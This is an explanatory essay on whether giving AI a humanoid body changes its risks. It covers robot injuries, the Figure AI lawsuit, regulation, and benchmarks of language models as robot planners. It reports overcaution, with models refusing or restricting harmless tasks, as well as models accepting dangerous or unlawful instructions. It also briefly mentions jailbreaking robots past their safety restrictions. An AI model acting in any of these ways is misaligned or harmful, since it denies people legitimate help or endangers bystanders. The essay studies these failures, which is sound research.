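# Embodied and Human-like AI: Whether a Body Changes the Risks and Whether It Would Make AI Safer

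## What it means to give an AI a body

Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine it controls, such as a self-driving car or a delivery robot that finds its own way along a pavement. Disembodied AI acts only through text, code and networks. It runs on physical computers but has no machinery of its own for moving things. One example is a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Another is a software agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line.

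A humanoid is a robot with roughly human proportions, usually two arms and two legs. An android is a humanoid that also looks like a person, with a face, skin and expressions.

### The proposal and the worry

Some people want to house an AI in a human-like body and teach it to live as humans do, with chores, injuries, friends and correction when it misbehaves. They hope this would improve alignment, the match between what an AI system aims at and what the people it affects want or would accept. They reason that most people who grow up among others come to care about them at least somewhat, and that nobody has managed to write that care down as a set of rules. Perhaps, then, engineers should try to reproduce the conditions in which it develops instead. The idea of educating a machine like a child goes back at least to the "child machine" that Alan Turing imagined in 1950, and the idea of giving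 it a body has scientific supporters today. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that safety could emerge if AI systems and people shared a sensitivity to bodily states such as those behind hunger and emotion. This is a conjecture, and according to the paper, nobody had yet tried the biological version of it on models that handle both text and images.

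Others find the idea creepy, dangerous or both. Part of the creepiness comes from looks. According to the uncanny valley hypothesis, people's liking for a figure drops sharply when it looks almost, but not quite, human. Pretence is also part of it, since a machine could act like a friend without being one. A robot that goes wrong can also hurt someone immediately. In *Embodied AI*, a survey of risks and policy, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) list hitting, cutting and maiming among the things such machines can do, with or without intent. They also cite experiments in which researchers got AI-controlled robots to ignore their safety restrictions with the same tricks that work on chatbots. And they expect social harm where people form close bonds with robots, especially those that companies sell as companions. People with these worries think a human-like body would add strength and charm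 to a system whose aims nobody can yet check.

### Six things that "a body" can mean

Kadambi and colleagues note that researchers have no consensus on what embodiment in AI is, yet both camps speak of "a body" as if it were one thing. Perlo and colleagues define embodied AI as systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action, which combines two conditions. They also concede that the term is partly a marketing device for distinguishing recent products from traditional robotics. "Embodiment" can refer to at least six properties, and in principle an engineer could build any one of them without the others.

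Actuators are the parts a machine uses to move matter, such as motors, grippers, wheels and valves. They make injury possible, and they don't have to be part of anything that resembles a body. A program that opens and shuts the sluice gates of a dozen dams has enormous power over matter, though it has no face and no particular location.

A system has a single location if all of it, including the computer that runs the model, is in one place at a time. Someone can then contain the whole system by locking up that machine, or stop it by unplugging the machine. A chatbot on a laptop with no network connection and no copies elsewhere meets this condition, although it cannot physically move objects. A robot that streams its camera images to a distant server for processing does not, because part of the system is on the server even though the robot's body is in one room.

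A system that learns through senses and movement gains knowledge by acting, perceiving what happens and adjusting. Developers often steer this process with a reward function, the rule that scores an AI's behaviour in training and so shapes what it comes to pursue. For example, the rule might add points for each metre walked and subtract points for each fall. A simulated creature can learn to cross a simulated landscape this way without any actuators, and Kadambi and colleagues count agents in virtual spaces as embodied for this reason. A machine that only replays a fixed sequence of motions does not learn from them, even though it moves physically.

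A system has needs and vulnerability when it must keep certain internal variables within range to continue working, and when the state of those variables changes what it does. In animals, the regulation of temperature, blood sugar and similar variables is called homeostasis. The machine counterpart is internal embodiment, in which lasting internal state variables, comparable to fatigue or need, regulate what the system does. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger has a minimal version, with one need that controls one behaviour. A program with no hardware of its own could have a much richer version if its designers gave it an energy store that ran down and made its behaviour depend on it.

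Human form means a human shape and appearance. A shop mannequin has human form but none of the other features on the list. Human proportions have some practical use, because stairs, door handles and tools fit them, but a human appearance mainly affects the people who see it. It makes anthropomorphism, the attribution of human thoughts, feelings or character to something that is not human, more likely.

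Human upbringing is training that resembles a childhood, in which the learner lives for a long time among people who look after it, correct it and gradually let it take part in what they do. This does not imply any particular hardware, and a disembodied AI could have some of it through conversation alone. Human children also bring social instincts to their upbringing. These are inborn drives, such as sympathy and the wish for approval, that shape how humans respond to one another. Giving an AI a similar childhood would not by itself give it these instincts.

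Six ordinary or near-ordinary systems are enough to pull these properties apart.

| System | Actuators | Single location | Learning through senses and movement | Needs | Human form | Human upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | No | Usually not | No | No | No | No |
| Software agent | Only by way of people or connected devices | Usually not | No | No | No | No |
| Factory arm | Yes | Usually | Seldom | No | No | No |
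| Teleoperated humanoid | Yes | No, the operator is elsewhere | No | Battery only | Yes | The operator's, not the machine's |
| Avatar in a simulated world | No | Only inside the simulation | Often | If programmed | On a screen | No |
| Robot fleet run by one model in a data centre | Yes, many sets | No | Possible, pooled across robots | In each robot, not in the model | Possible | No |

The chatbot has none of the six properties, but it can discuss hunger or a stubbed toe fluently because the people who wrote its training text had all of them. Kadambi and colleagues say that such models interpret "heat" without ever feeling warmth.

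The factory arm is the clearest example of a machine that is strong but has little intelligence. Perlo and colleagues place embodied AI in the overlap between classical robots and software agents, and they exclude many industrial machines because these lack autonomy and reasoning.

A teleoperated humanoid is a human-shaped robot that a person controls from a distance. Its actions reflect fully human values, shaped by a real childhood, because a person makes every decision. A bystander may have no way of knowing this, since the robot's human form and capable hands don't show who or what is controlling it.

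Intuitions about human bodies fail altogether with the fleet. A person who met one of the robots in a corridor would naturally treat it as an individual, but a single program controls them all, so locking one up does not stop the rest. Robots can also share what they learn. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences expects that developers could in time feed the experience of single robots back into shared models and pass it on to other machines, according to Global Times' *‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training* (2026).

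### How a humanoid works today

Designs vary by company, but a typical humanoid robot divides control into layers. Suppose someone asks it to clear the table.

1. Microphones and cameras pick up the spoken request and a view of the room.
2. An LLM, or a vision-language model (an LLM that also takes images), turns the request and the view into a plan: find the cup, grasp it, carry it to the sink, come back for the plate. This model may run on the robot or on a server far away.
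3. A vision-language-action model takes the current step of the plan together with fresh camera images and outputs robot movements. Perlo and colleagues describe the method as treating control as next-token prediction, a token being a fragment of text of the sort that an LLM produces one after another. Engineers can divide the range of each movement into a few hundred small intervals and assign a token to each, and the network then produces a reach of the arm in much the way it would produce a sentence. Some newer designs skip the tokens and generate a short burst of continuous motion instead. Other robots use a narrower learned controller for each skill.
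4. Faster and simpler controllers convert the desired movement into commands to the motors, many times a second, and keep the robot upright. The walking part is often a small neural network that learned its gait by trial and error in a simulator.
5. New images arrive, the robot corrects its grip or its course, and the planner moves on to the next step or revises the plan.

A person may take over the robot at any point by teleoperation, usually with a headset and hand-held controllers. In its release *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, describes most current uses of humanoids as specialised and often dependent on a human operator.

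Operators also produce much of the training data. The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work* describes a centre of more than 10,000 square metres in Beijing's Shijingshan district, where dozens of remotely controlled humanoids repeatedly pick up bottled water, put meal trays into microwave ovens and scan parcels. China had 64 such centres operating by the end of April 2026. The vision-language-action model learns to imitate the recorded actions. After this training, a robot's learned behaviour is largely fixed, Kris De Asis of the Openmind Research Institute told Global Times.

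Most present-day humanoids learn in the reverse order of a child. The part that interprets requests and chooses what to do learned first, from text and images on the internet. Engineers then attached a body and added recordings of hands at work. Whatever such a robot has learned about promises, pain or property came from reading. It did learn to walk by moving, at least in simulation, but nobody expects walking to teach it values. The behavior of today's humanoids, good or bad, is therefore no evidence for or against the proposal that human-like bodies make AI share human values, since nobody raised these robots in the way the proposers have in mind.

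In robotics, the view that the body should come first goes back largely to Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In essays from the early 1990s, he argued that intelligence grows out of a body's interaction with the real world, and that it was a mistake to start with reasoning over abstract symbols. He built insect-like robots that reacted to their sensors without any central model of their surroundings. His group later built a humanoid robot, Cog, hoping it would learn through contact with people.

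The "robot kindergarten" that opened in Beijing on 1 September 2026 reflects some of Brooks's outlook. It is a joint venture of the tactile-sensing company Tashan Technology and a team under Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). Global Times reports that when a robot there walks into a wall, it records the collision, tries again and changes its movement. De Asis admits that this is slower than imitation, and the hardware has to survive the learner's mistakes. A Tashan vice president says in People's Daily Online's *'Robot kindergarten' opens in Beijing* (2026) that the aim is to let robots learn as children do. In terms of the six properties, though, this is learning through senses and movement. The press accounts mention touch, balance and collisions but not anyone teaching a robot to share or apologise, so the kindergarten seems to provide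 less upbringing than its name suggests. These accounts date from the opening weeks, before there were results to report.

### How many humanoids there are, and where they work

The main published figures count production, shipments or sales. None of them counts humanoids in use, which has to be estimated.

China makes nearly all of the world's humanoids, and the latest official figure comes from its industry ministry. Wei Wei, a director general there, said on 19 October 2026 that production had passed 40,000 units by the end of June and would pass 100,000 this year (Zhang Jiaqi, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). He did not make clear whether the 40,000 was a running total or six months' output, but other counts suggest a running total. The research firm Interact Analysis puts world production in 2025 at a little over 20,000, according to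 Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026), and The Business Times puts world shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 19,100, which together come to roughly 40,000. If that reading is right, the ministry expects factories to build about four times as many humanoids in the second half of the year as in the first, which is a good reason to treat the 100,000 as uncertain until the year is over.

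Few humanoid robots are doing a job. Interact Analysis found that only about 10% of the 2025 machines, or about 2,000 robots, were in real-world applications, mostly small trials. The rest were used for research, data collection and entertainment. If the same share held for all 40,000, about 4,000 humanoids would have been at work in mid-2026. This estimate is rough, but probably the right order of magnitude.

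The International Federation of Robotics counts fewer sales for 2025, about 7,000, because it includes only full-size machines taller than 140 centimetres for commercial and professional use. The federation describes these as robots for applications beyond research, but its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* that many of the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for improving AI models. The federation's criteria also require a humanoid to operate autonomously, which seems inconsistent with its remark about teleoperation. For comparison, factories around the world run five million industrial robots, according to the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

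The Chinese ministry refers to more than 300 priority settings for testing and deploying embodied AI, including warehouses, catering, shops and household services. Carmakers are running pilots with a handful of humanoids per plant, or a few dozen at most, according to Bieller. Outside China, Figure AI, Apptronik and Agility Robotics had each shipped only tens of units in 2025, and Tesla was still testing its humanoid in-house, IT Brief UK reported. Sizeable long-term installations are largely absent, according to Interact Analysis. Very few humanoids have therefore spent months at a time with the same people, which is the least a human-like upbringing would require.

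## Injury and other physical harm

If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, someone still has to read the answer, believe it and swallow the pills, and they may notice the mistake at any of those steps. If a robot swings its arm into someone's face, nobody has that chance to catch the error. Backups and refunds can repair many software errors, but there is no comparable remedy for an injury such as a crushed hand. Some software errors are permanent too, as when a software agent deletes the only copy of a file.

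People also have very little time to intervene. Zou, Parikh and Segal (2025), in *Figure*, a profile of the American humanoid maker Figure AI, report that in the company's robots the layer that interprets the scene and the instruction runs seven to nine times a second, while the layer below it sends movement commands 200 times a second. People need about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, and by then the robot has received some 40 more commands. A supervisor can approve a plan, such as carrying a pan to the sink, but can't review each movement. Protection against a bad movement therefore has to be in place beforehand, whether through speed limits, padding, sensors that detect people, or a fence.

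A robot can injure people who never chose to use it. Unlike someone who opens a chatbot, a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot has not agreed to the encounter and may not know what the robot can do. Small children are at even greater risk because they walk up to moving machines out of curiosity.

Robots were dangerous long before they had much intelligence. The first known death caused by a robot was in January 1979, at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Robert Williams, a worker, had climbed into the storage racks to fetch parts by hand when the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle struck and killed him. A Michigan jury awarded $10 million in what appears to be the same case, which Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) treats as an early landmark in lawsuits against robot makers. Factories have mostly dealt with the danger by keeping people and robots apart, but makers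 of humanoids want to remove that separation so their robots can help people in places like kitchens and care homes.

### Which risks need a body

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into four groups: physical, informational, economic and social. They grant that many of these risks extend ones that disembodied AI already poses. Their examples can also be divided into harms that software can cause alone and harms that a robot adds.

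| Group | Risk | What software can do alone | What a robot adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate injury | Help a human attacker | The blow itself, from a robot that someone has hacked or tricked |
| Physical | Accidental injury | Give bad advice that a person follows | Collisions, dropped loads and falls |
| Informational | Loss of privacy | Collect data from chats, phones and fixed cameras | Cameras and microphones that move around a home |
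| Informational | Misinformation | Give false answers | Unsafe movements based on a misread scene |
| Economic | Job losses | Replace office work | Replacement of manual work |
| Economic | Inequality and concentrated power | Enrich those who own the models | Ownership of physical labour, and of physical force |
| Social | Bias | Make unfair decisions | Unfair treatment that can injure someone |
| Social | Unclear responsibility and opaque decisions | Leave users unsure whom to blame | The same uncertainty after an injury |
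| Social | Unhealthy attachment | Act as a companion in text or speech | Touch and physical presence |

Only direct injury and the loss of manual jobs require a machine that can move physical objects. The harms in the other rows can occur without a robot, and how much a robot adds to them varies a lot. Perlo and colleagues imagine a household robot that runs on a Chinese language model and feeds its American owners slanted information. A smart speaker could do nearly as much. Their example of a peacekeeping robot that discriminates by skin colour is more convincing, because the robot could act on a biased judgement and injure a passer-by within seconds.

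Perlo and colleagues also consider the objection that these risks are really a problem with LLMs, so that making LLMs safe would make robots safe. They answer that embodied AI can also fail in the particular application and in the organisation that runs it. This is clearly right for accidents. A robot with a faultless planning model may still hit someone because a sensor broke or a joint jammed. It may also have learned to move in a simulator whose floors were less slippery than real ones, a mismatch that roboticists call the reality gap. Perlo and colleagues also consider a swarm of robots that gets stuck in a traffic jam and runs people over while trying to free itself. The planning model can make errors of judgement as well. In one of their examples, a humanoid puts a full glass of milk on a sloping table because it doesn't predict what will happen next.

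Several reports describe industrial injuries rising after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. This is a reason for concern, but some or all of the injuries could have come from people working faster to keep up with the machines, rather than from robots hitting them. Strained backs, for example, would be counted in the same statistics.

### Why legs add a hazard

When someone presses the emergency stop on a typical factory arm, the motors lose power, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is, though it may still be trapping a hand. Much of robot safety relies on robots stopping this way, because cutting the power gives engineers a simple response to any fault they did not foresee.

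A two-legged humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If it loses power, it falls in about a second onto whatever is next to it. To stop safely, it has to squat or sit down before the motors switch off. It can do this only while its sensors, computer and leg motors all work, but people press emergency stops when one of those has failed. Drones have the same problem in flight. Perlo and colleagues note that British rules require drones to be able to return safely to the ground after a system failure or a lost connection.

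A short calculation gives an idea of how much energy is involved. Take a robot of 91 kg (200 pounds) and assume that its centre of mass drops 0.8 m as it topples. The energy released is mass × gravitational acceleration × height:

91 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 710 joules

A 10 kg sack would have to fall from a little over 7 metres to release as much energy. Smaller robots release less. Figure AI's first model, which weighed 60 kg according to Zou and colleagues, would release about 470 joules in the same drop. The Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid often used in shows, weighs about 32 kg and would release roughly 160 joules if its centre of mass dropped half a metre.

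The main limits for robots that share space with people are set in terms of force and pressure, so the figure of 710 joules can't be compared with them directly. These limits come from a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) incorporated into the 2025 edition of its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. For steady pressing or clamping, the specification allows up to 140 newtons on the chest and 110 on the abdomen. For a brief impact it allows twice as much, except on the head, where it allows no impact.

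The average force of an impact equals the energy absorbed divided by the stopping distance. If a surface absorbed all 710 joules within 10 centimetres, the average force would be 7,100 newtons. Over 30 centimetres, it would be about 2,400 newtons. Both are far above the limit, but the comparison is unfair because the floor normally absorbs most of the energy in a fall.

It is fairer to compare the energy of the fall with the energy a person could absorb before the force exceeded the limit. The specification models the chest as a spring with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. At the impact limit of 280 newtons, this spring compresses by about 11 millimetres and stores 1.6 joules. Even if only 1% of the fall's energy went into someone's chest, that would be 7 joules, more than four times what the limit allows.

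The calculation suggests that a heavy humanoid that lands on someone would almost certainly exceed limits that engineers wrote for slow arms on fixed bases, so its maker has to prevent the fall or keep people out of the area where it could land. This doesn't mean that the fall would usually kill. The limits derive from the point at which adult volunteers began to feel pain, well short of injury, and people survive far more. For example, a 90 kg rugby player who runs into an opponent at 3 metres per second carries about 400 joules of kinetic energy into the tackle.

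Zou and colleagues list Figure AI's safety plans as of early 2025, which included duplicate torque sensors, active measures to soften falls, and certified override systems. The company's third model has foam-padded limbs and tactile sensors that register a force of three grams, according to Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*. Padding lengthens the stopping distance by a centimetre or two, which helps a good deal when an arm bumps someone but rather little when the robot falls, and the tactile sensors don't help with a fall at all. A simpler remedy for falls is to put the arms and torso on a broad, heavy base with wheels, which stays upright when the power goes off. Such a robot can't climb stairs, but that would matter little in many warehouses and hospitals.

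### Humanoids that have hit people

The best-known incident of 2026 took place at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, in north-western China. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot in a blue clown wig was performing martial arts for a crowd when it kicked a small boy in the stomach, and he doubled up in pain. Video of the incident spread in early June. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* cites Shanghai Daily as reporting that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained staff were slow to react.

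It is less certain who was controlling the robot. The parents said that it was not autonomous and that staff were operating it, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). This claim should be treated with some caution because RT is a Russian state outlet and the parents had a dispute with the organisers. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), which draws on the South Korean news agency Yonhap, describes such shows as displays of pre-programmed moves and reports that the boy had leaned in close.

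The two accounts are compatible, since an operator can start a routine that the robot then plays back. The robot's behaviour after the kick also fits this explanation. Newsbomb's *Κίνα*, a Greek report, says the robot staggered backwards, recovered its balance and carried on with its programme, but calls the cause of the kick unclear.

If the movement was scripted or remotely operated, as seems likely, the kick is not evidence about AI's judgement. A robot that plays back a spinning kick need not register that a child is in front of it, although one commenter quoted by NDTV wrote, "That robot knew exactly what it was doing." This was an ordinary failure of machine safety, which a rope and a few metres of empty floor would probably have prevented.

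Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons, and experts told Lim that such a blow could cause a young child severe pain and might even damage internal organs. The figure is slightly below the 110 newtons that the industrial limits allow on an adult's abdomen even for steady pressure. This doesn't show that the kick is safe, because the limits describe adult workers rather than children of kindergarten age, and because a robot's kick has no single force. The force depends on what the foot hits and how quickly it stops.

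Other incidents have a similar character:

- In March 2026 a G1 injured a child at a festival in Shanxi Province when it swung its arm during a dance routine, according to Lim.
- At a school sports day in Xinjiang in May, a robot tripped, fell and went on throwing kung-fu kicks on the ground while the performers backed away. NDTV's explanation is that too many people had confused it. It may simply have continued its routine lying down.
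- At a robot sports competition in China, a robot left its track and ran into a spectator, Lim reports.

In the dance and sports day accidents, the robot most likely carried on with a set of movements after the situation had changed. The reports show that organisers already let the public, including children, stand within reach of machines that Lim describes as poor at noticing and avoiding sudden changes around them. They aren't enough to estimate how often such accidents happen, because harmless shows don't go viral and nobody publishes the number of performances.

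### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The most serious claims about the strength of humanoids come from a lawsuit, and no court has tested them. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. He also alleges that it dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to get a humanoid to market quickly.

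According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), Gruendel alleges that the company's impact tests on its second model, Figure 02, produced more than double the force needed to break an adult skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash into a refrigerator's steel door. Robotics and Automation News reports that the gash was three-quarters of an inch deep, while Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, reports a quarter of an inch, so at least one of these second-hand accounts is wrong.

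Gruendel also alleges that Figure AI may have misled two prospective investors. He says he prepared a safety plan for a presentation to them, and that the company "gutted" it in the same month it closed a large funding round. Figure AI told reporters that it dismissed him for poor performance and would show in court that his allegations are false. He is seeking damages and a jury trial. No ruling or settlement appears to have become public.

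The claim about skulls is the least surprising part of the case, though it attracted the headlines. Many industrial arms could break a skull, as could many machines in an ordinary garage. The allegation of a weakened safety plan would matter more, if it is true, because the danger depends on whether anything reliably prevents a robot from using that strength on a person. In March 2025, Zou and colleagues had presented Gruendel's work as part of the company's argument that its robots would be safe in homes. If the trial makes the impact tests public, outsiders would also have some measured contact forces for a full-size humanoid, in place of assumptions like those behind the 710 joules.

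### Standards and law

In May 2025, ISO announced that it would write a standard for humanoid robots, according to Perlo and colleagues. The project, ISO 25785-1, deals with robots on legs or wheels that need active control to stay upright. It addresses the hazard of falling directly, but only in industrial settings, so it would not cover a robot that falls in a living room. ISO projects often take around three years, so the final text may not arrive before 2028. Until then, makers can borrow from ISO 10218 for industrial robots and from ISO 13482 for service robots, which covers matters such as sensor reliability, but neither was designed for machines that become more dangerous when they lose power.

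Perlo and colleagues compared the rules of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom and found that the most developed ones concern cars and drones. Their best example is the British Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, which creates an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the fleet operator, that is legally liable whenever the vehicle drives itself. The Act covers only vehicles, but a similar role for household robots would establish in advance who is liable for an injury.

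Certification is the gap that most worries Perlo and colleagues. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, covers many robots and forbids a machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. This rule works for a robot that loads a press, but it excludes very little for a humanoid sold as able to do any household chore, because the defined task is nearly everything and the movement space is the whole home. Perlo and colleagues also doubt that laboratories used to testing materials and locking mechanisms could judge how such a robot will behave, and they point out that nobody has settled which regulator should be responsible. They find few established tests of whether a robot acts safely, and no law that requires makers to use the ones that exist.

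Their third concern is monitoring after the sale. They want robots to carry a "black box" that records what the sensors picked up in the minutes before an accident. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, while the EU's AI Act requires at least six months. Perlo and colleagues call this contradictory, but a company that keeps its data for a year satisfies both. The bigger problem is that the rules are vague about what to record. After an incident like the one in Xinjiang, investigators with a log of commands could tell within minutes whether a person, a script or a learned model had moved the leg.

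Amendments of June 2026 postponed some of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, according to Legal 500. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the EU's revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive expressly brings software and AI under strict liability, so an injured person has to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the maker was careless. Europeans will therefore have stronger rights to compensation before all of the rules meant to prevent injuries apply.

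A product liability lawyer writing on Mondaq sees no coherent set of federal rules in the United States for humanoids in the home. Injured people would have to rely on state product liability law, under which they can claim that the design was unreasonably dangerous, that the individual robot had a manufacturing fault, or that the maker failed to warn of a risk. The lawyer argues that design claims will be difficult because the robot's neural network changes as it learns in the home. That probably overstates how much today's humanoids learn after they leave the factory, but software updates raise much the same difficulty, since a robot may be running different software when it injures someone than when it was bought. Perlo and colleagues ask whether the hardware maker or the supplier of the new model would then be at fault.

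Failure to warn may be the easiest claim to bring against a maker. According to Mondaq, 1X Technologies' home robot NEO does roughly 60 to 70% of its work autonomously. For the rest, an operator in California takes over and can see into the buyer's home. A customer who gets hurt may not know whether a program or a person was controlling the robot, and a warning that covers only one of them would be incomplete.

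NEO can be bought or rented by subscription, and the choice could affect its maker's liability for injuries. American law has traditionally held manufacturers strictly liable for defects but service providers liable only for negligence. Legal 500 reports that courts have become more willing to apply product law to software and AI, which would make it harder for a company to escape strict liability by renting out its robots. Damages can be large, as in August 2025, when a Miami jury returned a $329 million verdict over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot.

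Lawsuits come after an injury, but a federal road safety agency also oversees cars in the United States. In June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo filed a recall of nearly 3,900 vehicles with the agency because a software fault made them ignore road closure signs. The country has no similar specialist agency for humanoids.

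## Whether safe answers become safe actions

Padding and speed limits protect people from a robot that moves badly, but they help much less when the robot correctly carries out a dangerous plan. In a typical humanoid, an LLM or a similar model chooses the plan. Its developer has usually trained it to refuse harmful requests, but most of that training is in conversation. A model that says it would never leave a knife among toys may still do so when it controls a robot arm.

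A planner can cause harm in at least three ways. First, it may not recognise a physical hazard. If someone asks a robot to put "the black brick" into a pot of water, the planner may not identify the brick as a lithium power bank, which can short-circuit and catch fire.

A model may also recognise a hazard in words and plan the dangerous act anyway. For example, it can explain why knives don't belong in a toy basket and then, when controlling a robot, reach for a knife to put in the basket.

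Harm may also come from a sequence of harmless steps. Suppose a robot is holding a can of compressed air, and its owner asks it to switch off the hob, then to put the can down in front of it. Each step is safe on its own, but the hob is still hot enough to make the can burst. Software agents can fail this way too, and *AgentHazard* (2026) tests them on harmful aims that emerge only from a series of plausible steps on a computer.

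Better cameras and more knowledge would help with the power bank but would do little about the knife, because the model can already identify what is wrong in that case.

### Whether better planners are also safer

In April 2026, Zhang, Qu and colleagues published the largest test of LLMs as robot planners, a benchmark of 12,279 tasks called DESPITE (*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*). An LLM generated the tasks from household planning exercises, a database of social norms and American hospital injury records. Human reviewers then removed about a third of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks.

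Each task describes the objects, the starting situation, the goal and the available actions in a formal planning language. The description might include a child near the table, for example. The model has to write a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and it isn't told which actions are dangerous.

A program scores the plan with a hidden danger counter that starts at zero. Putting a knife on the table raises the counter if a child is near the table, but putting it in a drawer does not. A plan counts as safe only if it reaches the goal with the counter still at zero. Because a program does the scoring rather than a second AI, the same plan always gets the same score.

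Zhang and colleagues ran 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of them, but it produced dangerous plans on more than 28%. To separate planning ability from safety, the researchers measured how often plans would work and how often they avoided danger, counting plans that wouldn't work in the second measure too.

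| Model | Plans that work | Plans that avoid danger, working or not |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 99.5% | 81.4% |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and "reasoning" means that the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. The share of plans that both work and are safe is roughly the product of the two columns:

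safe and working ≈ working × avoiding danger

This gives about 0.2% for the small Llama model (0.005 × 0.414) and about 27% for the large one (0.525 × 0.520). Nearly all of this more than hundredfold difference comes from the large model producing more plans that work, so counting only safe, successful plans would greatly exaggerate how much safer it is. Across the 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size added about 27 percentage points to the share of working plans and only 4.5 to the share that avoided danger.

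The flat trend may be partly an artefact of the scoring, which skips actions that don't exist in the task. A garbled plan can avoid danger because it never gets as far as the dangerous step. That would make the weakest planners look safer than they are and hide some real improvement with size. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 plans by hand and agreed with the automatic score every time, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

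On this evidence, more capable models mostly plan more competently, and a few also plan more safely. Three proprietary reasoning models avoided danger on 71 to 81% of tasks, well above the rest. Reasoning alone doesn't explain this, since it raised DeepSeek's rate of working plans by almost 48 points, but DeepSeek still avoided danger only 56.7% of the time. The three models' training probably matters, but the companies haven't published enough detail to tell which part of it.

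Those models date from 2025. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested sixteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Its benchmark has 1,092 single-image tasks and 540 tasks that show two to eight images in sequence from a job in progress. The images come from AI-generated video because real accidents are rarely filmed and are dangerous to stage.

The model must choose whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question, or go ahead with precautions. In the sequences, it can also fix a failure itself or call a human. Scoring has three levels. The model must pick the right response, then identify the risk behind it, and then propose a workable next action, including at least half of any required precautions. GPT-5 judged the explanations and actions and agreed with human experts on about 93% of a sample.

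Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing all three levels on 56.1% of the single images and 61.5% of the sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and 57.2%. Opus 5.5 was far more often too cautious than unsafe. It held back on 49.2% of the tasks it should simply have done, but wrongly went ahead in only 4.6% of the single-image cases that called for a refusal, a question or precautions.

Even in sequences where GPT-6 Astra rightly chose to take precautions and correctly named the risk, its proposed handling still failed 27.1% of the time.

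Cui and colleagues also trained two small models on 40,000 safety examples. The larger model's score on single images rose from 37.3% to 52.2%, and it stopped giving unsafe go-aheads in the sequences. But it also restricted 71.9% of the harmless sequences, up from 47.4%. A household robot that behaved like this would be safe but nearly useless, and its owner might well try to turn the caution off.

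A third benchmark, *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026), measures the gap between recognising a hazard and dealing with it. It places hazards in simulated kitchens, such as a phone in the sink where the robot is about to wash a butter knife. Given a written description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% of the hazards when asked about them, but dealt with only 60.1% when planning the robot's actions. From images alone, the figures fell to 52.5% and 33.1%, so poor perception and poor follow-through both contribute to unsafe plans.

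Agents also struggle with hazards that arise during a task. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on household tasks and checked whether they took each precaution at the right moment. With only a general reminder to consider safety, even the best models dealt with fewer than a third of the dangers they should have anticipated. Making Gemini 2.5 Pro reason explicitly about safety raised the share it dealt with from 30.3% to 62.9%, but it completed fewer tasks. The stronger models did much better when the researchers told them exactly which hazards to deal with.

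### Unfair and unlawful instructions

A robot can also wrong people without injuring them. In one DESPITE task, a delivery robot interrupts a church service instead of waiting. Social dangers like this, which include breaches of privacy, made up 18% of the tasks that all seven models in a panel handled safely and 40% of the tasks that all seven failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because sensors can detect a spill or a collision, whereas a robot has to infer consent and good timing.

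*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tested LLMs with the kinds of prompts researchers use to control robots, about matters such as how close to stand to someone, what facial expression to show, whom to rescue and how to help at home. Some models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people as untrustworthy, but not European or able-bodied people. When given free-form instructions, models accepted dangerous or unlawful tasks, such as taking away a person's mobility aid.

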